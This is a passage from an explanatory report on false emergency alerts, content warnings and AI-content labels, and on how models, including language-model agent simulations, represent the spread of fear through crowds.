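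The harm from a false alarm also depends on who responds. Ten false alarms a day come to 3,650 a year. If each one brought armed police, and one encounter in 10,000 ended in a shooting (an invented rate), the detector would cause a shooting about once every three years. The same detector would do much less harm if police waited for a guard to check the image. Choosing a detector's sensitivity requires testing, but the deployer can reduce the harm from each error without changing it.

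### Whether people ignore the next warning

After the Hawaii alert, FCC chairman Ajit Pai said that false alerts undermine confidence and make real warnings less effective (*Missile alert blunder leaves Hawaiians fearful, skeptical*, Los Angeles Times, 2018). This idea, known as the cry-wolf effect, is plausible, and some people in Hawaii asked on Twitter how they could trust the next alert. But their distrust that day doesn't establish that they would ignore a later warning.

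Sarah DeYoung, who led the volunteer survey, summarised the wider research as finding that false alarms generally do not cause people to disregard future ones. Her respondents, however, reported less trust in future missile warnings than in tsunami warnings. The false alarm may have damaged trust in missile warnings without affecting trust in other alerts. But Hawaii has experienced real tsunamis, so people may have trusted tsunami warnings more all along.

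Evidence from storms is mixed on whether false alarms make people less likely to heed later warnings. In a 1998 study of two hurricanes on the Carolina coast, the geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that an earlier unnecessary evacuation had little influence on whether residents left the next time. But the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. One possible reason is that people can follow a hurricane on the news for days and judge it for themselves. With a tornado they may have only minutes, so their response depends more on whether they trust the warning.

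People also seem to tolerate alarms that turn out to be unnecessary for them. Stogaitis reports that in a survey attached to Google's earthquake alerts, 79% of those who received an alert but felt no shaking still found it very helpful. In most of these cases there had been a real earthquake nearby, so the result does not show that people would forgive an entirely false alarm. Google ran the survey itself, and people who had switched off their alerts could not take part.

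Lost trust is more serious for phone alerts than for sirens because people can turn phone alerts off and miss the next warning. Someone who doubts a siren still hears it next time and may look outside. After the Los Angeles errors, which the county called a serious breach of public trust, an official asked residents not to turn off their alerts, according to LAist's *LA County has some answers*.

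An occasional false alarm with a prompt explanation probably will not make most people ignore the next warning. Frequent false alarms may, particularly if people have no other way to judge the danger. Guards and dispatchers who see every alarm from an automated detector are a greater concern. Ten false alarms a day would be normal for them, so studies of residents who experienced one or two are weak evidence of how they will respond.

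### What to put in an alert and a correction

Researchers who study warnings broadly agree that an alert should state its source, the danger, the area and time at risk, and what people should do. Each item helps with one of the steps between hearing the alert and acting on it. For example, a familiar source makes the alert easier to believe, and a precise area lets people tell whether it applies to them.

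Hawaii's message said what the danger was, which state was threatened and what to do, but not which agency sent it, when the impact would come or what counted as shelter. Officials had advised people to go into a substantial building, but many evidently did not know about this advice. Murthy and colleagues recommend including clear instructions, although it is hard to teach people what to do on a crowded phone screen. Mousavi notes that people can make better use of a few seconds of warning if they already know what the alert means.

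In Los Angeles, the wording was too vague about location to help people who had received the warning by mistake. The county has since added the date and time to its templates, which should make late alerts easier to recognise. The text is limited to 90 or 360 characters, depending on the version, so the county also includes a link to a map. The FCC has given phone companies until December 2026 to show people the emergency and their own position on a map.

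DeYoung recommends sending a warning through several channels, because people look for confirmation anyway. In Hawaii, some people concluded that the alert was false because the sirens were silent. They were right, but in a real attack a broken siren could have led people to the same conclusion. Alerts also lose meaning when officials use the same words in drills. WLRN's *FCC On Hawaii's Bogus Alert* (2018) reports that the FCC recommended that emergency workers stop using "this is not a drill" in exercises.

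A correction should go out on the same channel as the false alert so that it reaches everyone who received the alert. Hawaii's agency posted on social media 25 minutes before it corrected the alert on phones. The early posts helped, and 16% of DeYoung's respondents saw and shared a tweet from Tulsi Gabbard, then a member of Congress, saying that the alert was an error. But UC Irvine reports that some people did not know whether to believe the corrective tweets. Ontario's emergency agency was even slower in 2020, taking 108 minutes to send a second message correcting a false alert about a nuclear power station, according to Down To Earth's *False alerts — like the one sent during the Greater Los Angeles wildfires*.

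The deployer can send a correction before it knows the cause. People first need to hear that the alert was wrong, that there is no danger and that they can stop sheltering. Hawaii's agency knew all of this by 8:10 am and could have said it within 90 characters: "8:07 missile alert was FALSE. No missile. You can leave shelter. Hawaii Emergency Mgmt". A longer version could have added that Pacific Command had confirmed there was no launch, to help people who did not know which message to believe. The deployer can explain later what went wrong and describe any changes it has made.

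The deployer must be sure an alert was false before saying so, because a mistaken all-clear could bring people out of shelter during an attack. This is a reason to decide in advance who can confirm that an alert is false, and to have the all-clear already written. In June 2026, people in several Brazilian cities received an official "extreme" alert containing the word "misantropia" (misanthropy), according to O Popular. The cause was unclear and there was no sign that AI was involved, but recipients could not tell from the message whether there was any danger.

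Responders need the correction as urgently as the public does. If a detector's alarm has sent armed police to a school, the person who rules out a weapon needs a direct line to the dispatcher and the authority to call the officers back before they reach the student.

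## Content warnings and labels

Content warnings and labels require less action from people than emergency alerts do. They appear with a video, post or article, and can affect whether people look at it, how they feel about it and whether they believe it.

A content warning, or trigger warning, tells people that material may distress them, so that they can prepare for it or avoid it. A label on a disputed claim, such as "False", is meant to make people less willing to believe or share the claim. Labels on AI-made content can explain how an image was made or warn that it could mislead, as Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *Labeling AI-generated media online*. If a platform only wants to explain that AI made a picture, it should not count lower belief in the accompanying story as a success, because the story may be true.

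In the experiments on these labels, AI had produced some of the images and videos, but no AI system decided which ones needed a warning.

### Warnings about distressing material

*A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) combined the results of 12 studies. Most of these randomly assigned participants to see a warning or not, then measured their reactions straight away. *Helping or Harming?* describes an experiment of this kind, in which 451 trauma survivors read passages from world literature with or without warnings. The warnings did not appear to help, even for people who probably had post-traumatic stress disorder.

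The study counts in the table come from the Association for Psychological Science's *Caution*, and the combined effect sizes come from a 2022 preprint of the meta-analysis, which Life in Mind summarises. An effect size (*d*) is the difference between people with and without a warning, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Studies | Effect size (*d*) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress before viewing | 5 | 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.77 |
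| Distress after viewing | 9 | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.10 |
| Avoidance | 5 | 0.06 | −0.09 to 0.21 |
| Comprehension | 3 | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.14 |

Warnings therefore made people more anxious while they waited to see the material, but did not reduce their distress afterwards. If anxiety follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.43 means that the average person with a warning was more anxious than about 67% of people without one. The interval around that figure is wide, from 54% to 78%. Warnings also did not reliably make people avoid the material, and in some circumstances made them more likely to look at it.

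Heterodox Academy's *The Illusion of 'Following the Science' in the War Over Trigger Warnings* suggests a reason for this. A warning gives people information, but they may not know how to use it to manage their feelings. When people in one study were asked what came to mind on seeing a warning, most mentioned no helpful way of coping.

Trauma survivors were well represented, since 142 of the 144 effect sizes came from samples that included them. But the more than 7,000 participants came from just four English-speaking countries, and The Mental Elf's *Trigger warnings* notes that most studies lasted a single session. Those studies could not show how seeing warnings every day affects people. People who agree to an experiment may also feel less free to skip the material than they would at home.

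Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025) describes a diary study in which 261 people aged 17 to 25 recorded the warnings they saw in everyday life over seven days. Nearly 90% of those who saw a warning chose to view the material anyway, mostly out of curiosity. People with more symptoms of trauma, anxiety or depression were no more likely to avoid it. Bridgland, who led the study, thinks warnings can make material more tempting. The study cannot establish this because it did not measure how many people would have looked at the same posts without a warning.

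Setionago (2026), in *How the wording of a trigger warning changes our psychological response*, reports that Hannah Willems and colleagues showed 143 adults a violent 12-minute film. One group first read a detailed warning, another read only that the film might be distressing, and a third saw an age restriction. All three groups were similarly anxious before and after the film, although warnings usually raise anxiety beforehand. But over the next three days, people who had read the vague warning had more unwanted memories of the film than those who had read the detailed one.

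This conflicts with the meta-analysis, which found little difference between vague and specific warnings. The groups in the experiment had only about 48 people each, and overall distress did not differ between them, so the result needs repeating. But *How to Design a Trigger Warning* (Willems, Glombiewski and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract covering two studies, also favours warnings that describe both the material and the reactions it may cause.

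People can want a warning even if they expect it to upset them. In *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings* (Sevincer, Tenbrueggen and Sokolis, 2024), 83% of the German students surveyed wanted warnings before upsetting material, though 60% expected a warning to make them feel worse beforehand. Some may value having the choice, and in Willems's experiment all groups felt respected. A warning can also serve a cultural purpose, such as telling Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander viewers that a programme shows someone who has died. A deployer should therefore not drop every warning that fails to reduce distress, but a warning's popularity doesn't prove that it protects people.

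### When a warning gives people nothing to do

Research on fear appeals, messages that describe a threat to persuade people, may help explain why warnings often have little effect. According to a model by the communication researcher Kim Witte, people who feel threatened try to reduce the danger if they think they can do something useful about it. Otherwise, they try to reduce their fear, for example by denying the danger or dismissing the message as manipulation. A smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung but has no idea how to quit may look away.

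In a 2000 meta-analysis, Witte and Mike Allen found that people reacted most defensively to messages that presented a strong threat but gave them little sense that they could do anything about it. In a larger 2015 meta-analysis of about 27,000 people, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals, on average, moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction (*d* = 0.29). The effect was larger when the message described a useful action, but they found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

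The two findings are compatible, because some people can become defensive while others are persuaded. Together they suggest that a label that only warns of danger will usually be less effective than one that also suggests a useful action, though it won't necessarily do harm. But much of this research concerns health campaigns, and people may look at a label on a post for only a second.

More direct evidence comes from *Including cognitive emotion regulation instructions on sensitive-content screens reduces distress* (2025), in which researchers added coping instructions to the blurred screens that cover upsetting images on social media. In one study, participants first learned to distract themselves or to think about an image differently, then reported less distress when the screen reminded them to use either technique. In another, participants randomly assigned to receive distraction instructions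 also reported less distress than those who received none. Participants may have guessed which answer the researchers hoped for, but the results fit the idea that a warning works better when it gives people something to do. The same principle applies to emergency messages.

### Do people believe labelled posts less?

Labels on disputed claims generally work as intended. The Psychologist reports a meta-analysis of 21 studies with 14,133 participants, in which warning labels helped even among people with little trust in fact-checkers.

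In *People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong*, Horne and Nevo (2025) ran three experiments with 1,313 people and found that participants relied on warning labels even when the researchers had put them on the wrong headlines. An AI classifier that mislabelled genuine evacuation advice could therefore do harm.

The effect of a label on AI-made content depends on its wording. Wittenberg and colleagues showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-generated images. Every label they tested lowered belief in the post's claims. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations and "Manipulated" by 0.27. In the second, labeling the image as both AI-generated and potentially misleading lowered it by 0.34. But labeling an image only as AI-generated had little effect on whether people said they would share or like the post.

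Other studies also find that AI labels affect some judgements more than others. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), which used a representative sample of British adults, found that labels lowered accuracy ratings but had limited other effects. *From AI labels to trust* reports that labels on AI-generated videos lowered perceived authenticity but had no direct effect on trust, perceived risk or willingness to share. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans found policy arguments equally persuasive whether the researchers attributed them to an AI model, a human expert or nobody.

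These results probably differ because a photograph of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if a camera took it, so learning that AI made the image removes the reason to believe it. But an argument for paying student athletes gives the same reasons even if AI wrote it.

Most of the evidence suggests that labels lower belief in the material they are attached to, but a few findings contradict this. The Debrief reports an experiment with more than 400 people in which an AI label made scientific misinformation seem more credible and correct information less credible. A deployer cannot assume that labels will reduce belief only in falsehoods.

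### Effects on unlabelled material

Labelling some posts can also change what people think of the rest. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) asked 1,568 Americans which news headlines they would consider sharing. Without labels, participants said they would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When the researchers stamped "FALSE" on three-quarters of the false headlines, the figure fell to 16.1% for those headlines but rose to 36.2% for the false ones without a stamp. Some participants evidently took a missing stamp as a sign that fact-checkers had approved the headline.

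That inference can be reasonable. Suppose a reader thinks a headline has a chance *p* of being true, and that fact-checkers label a share *c* of false headlines and never make mistakes. If the headline has no label, the reader's belief in it should become

*p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))

With *p* at 50% and *c* at 75%, belief rises to 80%. Pennycook and colleagues used a fuller version of this model that also allows for mistakes by fact-checkers. The table shows what happens when readers misjudge how much fact-checkers cover, assuming that nobody believes a labelled headline and that belief in every headline starts at 50%.

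| Share of false headlines readers think have labels | Actual share | Belief in unlabelled headlines | Average belief in all false headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 56% | 44% |
| 75% | 75% | 80% | 20% |
| 75% | 5% | 80% | 76% |

In this example, labels do more harm than good if the share of headlines actually checked is less than half of what readers assume. Participants in Pennycook's experiment knew that fact-checkers had covered 75% of the headlines, and labels cut their average willingness to share false ones from 29.8% to about 21%. If a platform labelled only 10% of false headlines and its users reacted just as strongly, the average would instead rise from 29.8% to about 34%. Users would probably react less strongly if they knew how little the platform had checked.

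The effect disappeared when the researchers also stamped "TRUE" on headlines that fact-checkers had verified, because a missing stamp then meant that nobody had checked the headline. A platform could also label the content it has verified, or say plainly how much of its content it checks.

AI labels seem to have a similar but smaller effect. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users six real and six AI-made images in April 2025. Some participants saw labels on three of the AI-made images. The labels made those images seem less authentic by about 0.27 standard deviations, and the unlabelled images more authentic by about 0.06. The increase was clearer for real photographs than for unlabelled AI images, which would be a benefit, but the study was too small to confirm this difference. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated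 Media Online*, based on experiments with 11,044 people, also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Labels on AI images also made people less willing to believe and share posts whose claims were true.

*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes another study with both kinds of error. After seeing AI labels, people became more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images and more sceptical of true claims with labelled AI images. They seem to have taken labels about the images as evidence about whether the claims were true.

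### General warnings about fakes

A general warning that fakes exist can lower belief in genuine material. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a video of a fictional official admitting to taking a bribe. Participants rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). For the real video, the average rating fell from 2.18 with no warning to 1.49 when a message beforehand reminded viewers that deepfakes exist, although viewers were no more likely to think the video was fake.

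A specific warning that the video was a deepfake did not fully work either. People who saw the fake video after this warning gave an average rating of 0.62, compared with −0.29 for people who saw a version with the confession hidden by background noise. Some relied on the confession despite saying they knew the video was fake. The groups had only 34 to 48 people each, and participants may have assumed that the official was guilty within the fictional story. Clark and Lewandowsky still advise against general deepfake warnings, because these may spread distrust without helping people identify fakes. During a flood, a general warning could make people doubt real footage of a blocked road, though these experiments did not test emergencies.

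Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults a news article with either a real agency photograph or a similar AI image. Many of those who saw the real photograph thought it was AI-made, and they were about ten percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter. People who already distrusted the outlet may have been more likely to suspect its photographs, so the suspicion may not explain the whole difference.

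### From one reader to a frightened population

These studies measured individuals, usually once and often online, so none of them shows panic spreading through a population, whether panic means extreme fear or disorderly flight. Pawelczyk and colleagues left out likes and comments to isolate the effect of the label, but this also removed the reactions that people use in social appraisal.

An experiment on isolated individuals can miss most of a reaction that spreads. Suppose a warning makes 1% of people send an alarming message to their friends, and each person who sends one leads *R* others, on average, to do the same. If *R* is below 1 and the population is large, the share who eventually send a message is

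1% ÷ (1 − *R*)

This comes to 2% if *R* is 0.5, and 10% if *R* is 0.9. If *R* is above 1, the messages keep spreading until no new people are left to persuade. An experiment that tested each person alone would find 1% in every case. Such experiments may also underestimate how much a label calms people, because reassurance spreads in the same way.

To measure how a warning's effects spread between people, researchers would have to assign whole communities to different conditions. For example, a platform introducing a warning about flood rumours could randomly divide 200 towns into three groups and show the warning to nobody in the first group, a tenth of users in the second and nearly everyone in the third. Over the following weeks, researchers would repeatedly survey the same residents about their fears and beliefs, and record emergency calls, unusual purchases and journeys out of town.

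Residents who had not seen the warning themselves would be the most informative. If they became more frightened, or left in greater numbers, in towns where many of their neighbours had seen it than in towns where few had, the reaction would have spread from person to person. People also have online contacts in other towns, so the researchers might have to group users by whom they talk to rather than where they live.

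## Simulating frightened populations

Experiments on whole towns are slow and expensive, and researchers cannot frighten a population to see how it responds, but they can simulate one. The simplest simulations are a single equation, while the most elaborate use a language model for each simulated person. Extra detail does not by itself make a forecast more accurate, because each addition brings assumptions that researchers have to check.

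### Treating alarm as an infection

The basic model borrows an equation from the study of epidemics. Let *I* be the share of the population that is alarmed, *β* the rate at which alarmed people alarm others, and *γ* the rate at which they calm down. Then

d*I*/d*t* = *βI*(1 − *I*) − *γI*

The first term is the rate at which people become alarmed. It is largest when half the population is alarmed, because many people are then spreading alarm and many others are still calm and can catch it. The second term is the rate at which people calm down. People who have calmed down can become alarmed again straight away, which makes this an "SIS" model (susceptible, infected, susceptible).

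The alarmed share stops changing when the two terms are equal, at *I* = 1 − *γ*/*β*. With *β* = 0.6 and *γ* = 0.2 per minute, it settles at 67%. The table shows what different messages would do if 1% of people were alarmed at the start. (The rates are invented.)

| Message | *β* | *γ* | Final share alarmed | Minutes to get halfway there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.2 | 67% | 10 |
| Doubles the calming rate | 0.6 | 0.4 | 33% | 17 |
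| Halves the spread | 0.3 | 0.2 | 33% | 35 |
| Triples the calming rate | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0% | Alarm fades from the start |

A message that reassures people and one that stops them passing on rumours can lead to the same final level of fear, but the population may reach that level at different speeds. The difference matters if the deployer needs time to send a correction. A researcher who fitted the model only to the final level could not tell which kind of message had worked.

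*β* and *γ* can change, but the basic equation doesn't explain why. It assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else and reacts in the same way. It also leaves out the danger, so in the model a crowd facing a real fire calms down as quickly as one that heard a car backfire. Still, it can be a reasonable first approximation. *Towards a Characterization of Behavior-Disease Models* shows that when frightened people make others fearful of a disease, the early spread of fear follows an SIS pattern.

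### When fear changes the danger

Fear can make people act in ways that reduce or increase the danger. To model this, Epstein, Parker and colleagues (2008) let a disease and the fear of it spread together in *Coupled Contagion Dynamics of Fear and Disease*. They did not define fear, but suggested thinking of it as "concerned awareness". In their model, people catch the disease only from the sick but can catch fear from anyone who is sick or scared. Fear therefore spreads faster than the disease, even if both are equally easy to catch from a single contact.

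Frightened people may stay at home, which slows the disease. The later paper *Triple contagion* explains how this can produce a second wave. As cases fall, fear fades and healthy people go out again. Some people are still infectious, so the disease spreads among those who had stayed at home.

Epstein and colleagues also built an agent-based model, a simulation in which many decision-makers follow rules and affect one another. They placed 1,800 simulated people on a grid and varied what those people did when frightened. Each result in the table is an average over 30 runs.

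| What frightened people do | Share who catch the disease | Runs in which the disease crosses the whole grid |
|---|---|---|
| All carry on as normal | 99.9% | Not reported |
| All hide | 27.8% | 17% |
| 90% hide, 10% carry on | About a third | 27% |
| 90% hide, 10% flee | 64% | 92% |

When nobody fled, fear reached people before the infection did, so they had time to hide. These frightened people formed a moving buffer between the disease and those who had not yet heard of it. A few infected people who fled could cross this buffer and start new outbreaks beyond it.

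Epstein and colleagues assumed the 10% figure rather than estimating it from data. They had historical grounds for including flight, such as the 1878 yellow fever outbreak in Memphis, when more than 25,000 people, almost half the population, left the city. The residents had a good reason to leave, so this is not evidence of groundless fear.

The model gives deployers a reason to be careful about reassuring people. If fear is keeping people at home during an epidemic, a message that calms them could increase infections.

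*Simulating nationwide coupled disease and fear spread in an agent-based model* (Kitson, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to a simulated population of 322 million, based on US census data. Fear could spread through personal contact and through local newspapers and broadcasters. A media outlet began to spread fear once enough of its staff were afraid, and began to counter it once local infections had fallen far enough.

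Kitson and colleagues varied how often frightened people stayed at home and how well precautions such as masks protected them. When fear spread only through contact, second waves appeared in a very narrow range of settings, and changing one setting by 0.05 could remove them. When media outlets were added, most settings produced two waves. They suggest that for a second wave to occur, fear has to spread faster than the disease and then fade faster, and that broadcasting speeds up both.

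The outlets reduced infections in some cases and increased them in others. When every frightened person stayed at home, the outlets cut the share infected from about 60% to just over 40%. Without the outlets, people who stayed at home also stopped frightening others, so fear never spread far ahead of the disease. In another case, where fewer people stayed at home but precautions were effective, the outlets raised the share infected from 7% to 19%, probably because they were too early in telling people to relax.

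These results cover only simulated outlets that reach their own neighbourhood, and nobody measured how often a real broadcast makes a person afraid. Simulating 322 million people makes the results look more precise than they are, because all of those people can follow the same mistaken rule.

### Passing fear between individuals

ASCRIBE, a model that Bosse, Hoogendoorn and colleagues (2012) introduced in *Modelling collective decision making in groups and crowds*, gives each person a level of fear between 0 and 1 instead of dividing people into calm and alarmed. The strength of one person's influence on another is

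sender's expressiveness × channel strength × receiver's openness

Suppose the sender is very expressive (0.8), noise weakens the channel (0.5) and the receiver is moderately open (0.5). The strength is the product of these three factors, 0.2, so no fear passes if any of them is zero. In the simplest version of the model, the receiver closes 20% of the gap between their own fear and the sender's in each unit of time. A receiver at 0.2 facing a sender at 0.9 rises to 0.34 after one unit.

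With this rule alone, nobody can become more frightened than the most frightened person present, so ASCRIBE also allows people to amplify what they pick up. Suppose two people both have a fear level of 0.5 and amplify fully. An upward bias moves each towards 1 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75, and their fear keeps rising. A downward bias moves each towards 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and they calm each other down. The modeller's choice of bias can therefore decide whether the crowd ends up terrified.

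Beliefs and intentions spread in the same way, so a simulated person can learn from others that an exit is blocked. Strong fear makes people more open to relevant information and less open to other information. Bosse and colleagues based the model on research into mirror neurons, brain cells that respond when a person sees someone else act. It therefore treats fear as something people largely absorb from others, but the experiments on group membership suggest that people also judge what another person's fear means. A modeller could partly allow for this by giving members of the same group stronger channels to one another.

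Bosse and colleagues tested the ASCRIBE model on an incident in Amsterdam's Dam Square on 4 May 2010. During a two-minute silence for the dead, one person started shouting. People fled, and several went to hospital with fractures and bruises. The simulation reproduced the incident better when emotions, beliefs and intentions could spread than when they could not. But the researchers had tuned some parameters to this same incident, so the result shows that the model can fit the event, which is easier than predicting a new one.

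In *Empirical evaluation of computational fear contagion models in crowd dispersions*, Tsai, Bowring and colleagues (2013) used videos of two real crowds to compare an earlier model from Bosse's group with an epidemic-style model. The model from Bosse's group matched both crowds' behavior more closely. Tsai and colleagues attributed this to the model representing different degrees of fear and giving nearby people more influence than distant ones.

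The comparison is useful because it uses records of real people, but video shows their movement, not their fear. If everyone in a square hears the same bang, they may all start running without influencing each other, and a contagion model could still match their paths.

### People as particles

The physicists Dirk Helbing, Illés Farkas and Tamás Vicsek published the most influential model of crowd movement in 2000, in the paper that made "panic" a common term among modellers. The model treats people as particles. Each person accelerates towards a desired speed and direction, while other people and walls push them away. Friction slows people when their bodies touch.

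The model includes a panic parameter, *p*, which runs from 0 to 1 and affects where a person tries to go:

direction = (1 − *p*) × own choice + *p* × neighbours' average direction

If someone wants to go east while everyone nearby is heading north, at *p* = 0.25 they go 18 degrees north of east, mostly following their own plan. At *p* = 0.75, they go 72 degrees north of east, mostly following the crowd. In a simulated smoke-filled room where people could not see the exits, the crowd escaped best at intermediate values of *p*. Some people had to search for an exit, and others had to follow those who found one.

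The modellers could also make the simulated people want to move faster. Above a certain desired speed, the crowd took longer to get through a door because people pressed together and jammed.

Disaster researchers object that a model like this assumes the panic it appears to explain. The parameter *p* measures copying, and nothing in the equation makes the person who copies irrational or even afraid. Following a stranger through smoke may be the best thing to do. The simulated people also cannot queue, wait for a relative or pick up someone who has fallen, so the model cannot produce the kind of help that survivors of the Beverly Hills fire and the Cincinnati crush described.

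The objection does not affect the physics of the jam, because people can block a door whatever they feel. A deployer can reasonably use this kind of model to estimate how many people a doorway can handle, but not to predict whether they will push. *A Coupled SFM-ASCRIBE Model* combines these forces with ASCRIBE so that emotions can affect movement, but the result depends on the assumptions of both models.

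### Crowds of language-model agents

None of the models so far uses AI, and in each the modeller sets the rule for how people influence each other. Durupinar (2026) removed that rule in *How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents*. A conventional simulator moves the agents, while a language model, usually Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, determines what each agent feels and shows to the others.

About every three seconds, each agent receives a written description of what it can see and hear. It can see people up to 8 metres away if nothing blocks the view, and hear a scream from 20 metres. The prompt also includes the agent's personality, mood, situation and recent memories. The language model returns a new mood, along with a facial expression, gesture, sound and way of moving. Neighbours then perceive these and respond. Durupinar counts an agent as alarmed when its mood is both unpleasant and agitated.

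In one experiment, 26 agents stood along a narrow lane 80 metres long, with four frightened agents at one end. Over 30 runs, alarm travelled down the lane at about one metre a second. Of the agents within 12 metres of the source, 97% became alarmed, compared with 15% of those farthest away. The distance the alarm travelled ranged from 19% of the lane in one run to all of it in others.

When Durupinar prevented the agents from perceiving each other's expressions, the average share of alarmed agents fell from 60% to 9%. Restoring only voices raised it to 48%, only gestures to 31%, and only faces to 16%. The agents' written reasoning suggests why gestures had more effect than faces. The agents treated a person shielding themselves as evidence of a threat, but a fearful face more as a sign of that person's own feelings. This resembles social appraisal, although a language model's stated reasons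 may not be what produced its answer.

The spread of alarm is unsurprising, because each agent's prompt describes what its neighbours are doing. Durupinar acknowledges this and treats the pattern of the spread as the finding. That pattern is sometimes hard to interpret too. In a simulated evacuation, agents near alarmed neighbours were more alarmed, but neighbours' alarm no longer predicted an agent's next change of mood once the analysis allowed for differences between runs and the passage of time. The agents also knew about the emergency directly, so they could have become frightened together without copying one another.

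In a longer version of the evacuation, 24 agents gathered in a safe area outside. The share of agents who were alarmed rose from 5% to 47% within 20 seconds, then settled at 22% on average. Individual runs ended anywhere between 0% and 76%, so the average is a poor guide to what a single crowd would do.

The SIS equation reproduced this plateau fairly well, but could not match both the early peak and the later level with the same values of *β* and *γ*. Durupinar also tried replacing *βI*(1 − *I*) with *βI*ʰ(1 − *I*). If *h* is above 1, alarm spreads disproportionately faster as more people are alarmed, and may need a critical mass to persist. For example, with *h* = 2, *β* = 0.6 and *γ* = 0.1, alarm dies out if fewer than 21% of people are alarmed at the start, and settles at 79% if more are. The best fit had *h* close to 1, so there was no sign in these small crowds of the tipping points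 in Granovetter's threshold model.

### Personality and the choice of model

Durupinar exposed simulated crowds to an ambiguous alarm and varied their average neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious. No agents were frightened at the start. When average neuroticism was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, agents showed outward signs of alarm in 4% of their decisions. The figure rose to 70% at 0.6 and 98% at 0.9.

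These numbers partly reflect the language model's associations with neurotic people. When Durupinar removed the personality description from the prompt in a separate test of single decisions, the difference between anxious and stable agents disappeared. Durupinar warns that these associations may be stereotypes from the model's training data. A deployer who asked how an "anxious neighbourhood" would react to a siren might therefore get a percentage based only on a stereotype.

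Adding four calm agents to an evacuating crowd helped only a little. The share of decisions in which the others showed signs of alarm fell from 46% to 31%, but the others were still in an alarmed mood 69% of the time. Leaders in older models can calm a crowd much more strongly because the modeller built in that effect.

The choice of language model mattered even more. When Durupinar repeated the lane experiment with GPT-4o mini, none of the agents beyond the original four became alarmed in any of 20 runs. The four frightened agents showed signs of alarm in 3% of their decisions, compared with 98% under Gemini. Their neighbours had almost nothing to react to, so this experiment cannot show whether GPT-4o mini agents would catch alarm from someone who was screaming. But switching models can change whether a forecast shows alarm spreading.

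The crowds were also small and sparse, with 10 to 26 agents who typically saw one to three others. The simulations could not reproduce a dense crush in which people at the back do not know that someone has fallen. Durupinar did not compare the simulations with human crowds, and advises against basing safety decisions on them alone.

### Predicting "panic" after Hurricane Sandy

PanicCognitivePath is meant to predict which people will panic in a disaster and when. *When Cognitive Graphs Meet LLMs* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tests it on 9,065 Twitter users who posted before and after Hurricane Sandy struck the United States in October 2012. Unlike Durupinar's study, this one compares the simulation with records of real people. But the records are tweets, and the value of the comparison depends on how the researchers decided which ones showed panic.

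Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *Psychology-driven LLM Agents for Explainable Panic Prediction on Social Media* that GPT-4o first labelled about 1,000 tweets and human reviewers checked its answers. The researchers then trained a smaller AI classifier on the results and used it to label the rest. The two papers differ on whether there were two or three rounds of human review.

To be labeled as panic, a tweet had to be about the hurricane or an emergency it had caused. The reviewers could then count descriptions of damage, requests for help, anxious wording, or worries about when the power would come back, so a calm request for food could qualify. GPT-4o also applied the panic label to a tweet, apparently from Chicago, about bad weather and "creepy clouds" that the writer thought looked like a face.

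The labels thus measure the words people posted. They do not show whether anyone fled, hoarded food or felt extreme fear, and a terrified person with a dead phone would count as calm.

One tweet labeled as panic was enough to classify a user as panicked, so even a low error rate matters. Users posted an average of 126 tweets each after the hurricane arrived. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in 500 tweets that showed no panic (an invented rate) and its errors were independent, a calm user with 126 tweets would have a 22% chance of being classified as panicked. People who tweeted more were more likely to be classified as panicked, regardless of how they felt.

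PanicCognitivePath makes its predictions in three-hour steps:

1. It calculates how close the danger seems to each user. The formula amounts to the storm's severity divided by (1 + days from landfall) × (1 + distance) × (2 − *n*), where *n* is the share of the people the user follows who have already panicked.
2. If the result is below a threshold, the user stays calm. Otherwise, the language model Qwen2.5-72B plays the user and answers 18 questions about being prepared for a disaster. It relies on a profile drawn from the user's earlier tweets.
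3. Fixed rules turn the answers into scores from 1 to 5 for three desires: safety, control and certainty. A desire becomes active above 3.5.
4. The chance of panic is the share of desires that are active, multiplied by their average score divided by 5. With two active desires and an average score of 4, it is 2/3 × 4/5, or 53%.
5. A random draw decides whether the user panics. The outcome then affects *n* for the user's followers in the next step.

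The assumptions are easier to inspect here than in a single prompt that asks whether someone will panic. For example, the first formula implies that a danger seems twice as great when everyone a user follows has panicked as when nobody has. The researchers chose this weighting on theoretical grounds rather than estimating it from data. Oddly, the published scoring table also appears to give a user who expects to stay calm and cope well higher scores for safety and control, and so a higher chance of panic.

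### How good were the predictions?

The researchers compared PanicCognitivePath with 12 other methods, including epidemic-style equations, rule-based simulations, trained neural networks and systems built on language models. Each method predicted whether a user would panic at landfall, panic later or not panic at all. The table shows some of the methods, with a simple guess added for comparison. The peak is the largest number of users panicking in the same three-hour step.

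| Method | Users classified correctly | Predicted peak (actual: 665) | Error in peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| PanicCognitivePath | 75.7% | 712 | 7% |
| E-USIM (neural network) | 65.0% | 180 | 73% |
| Guessing that nobody panics | 64.3% | 0 | 100% |
| SLIRS (epidemic-style model) | 63.1% | 186 | 72% |
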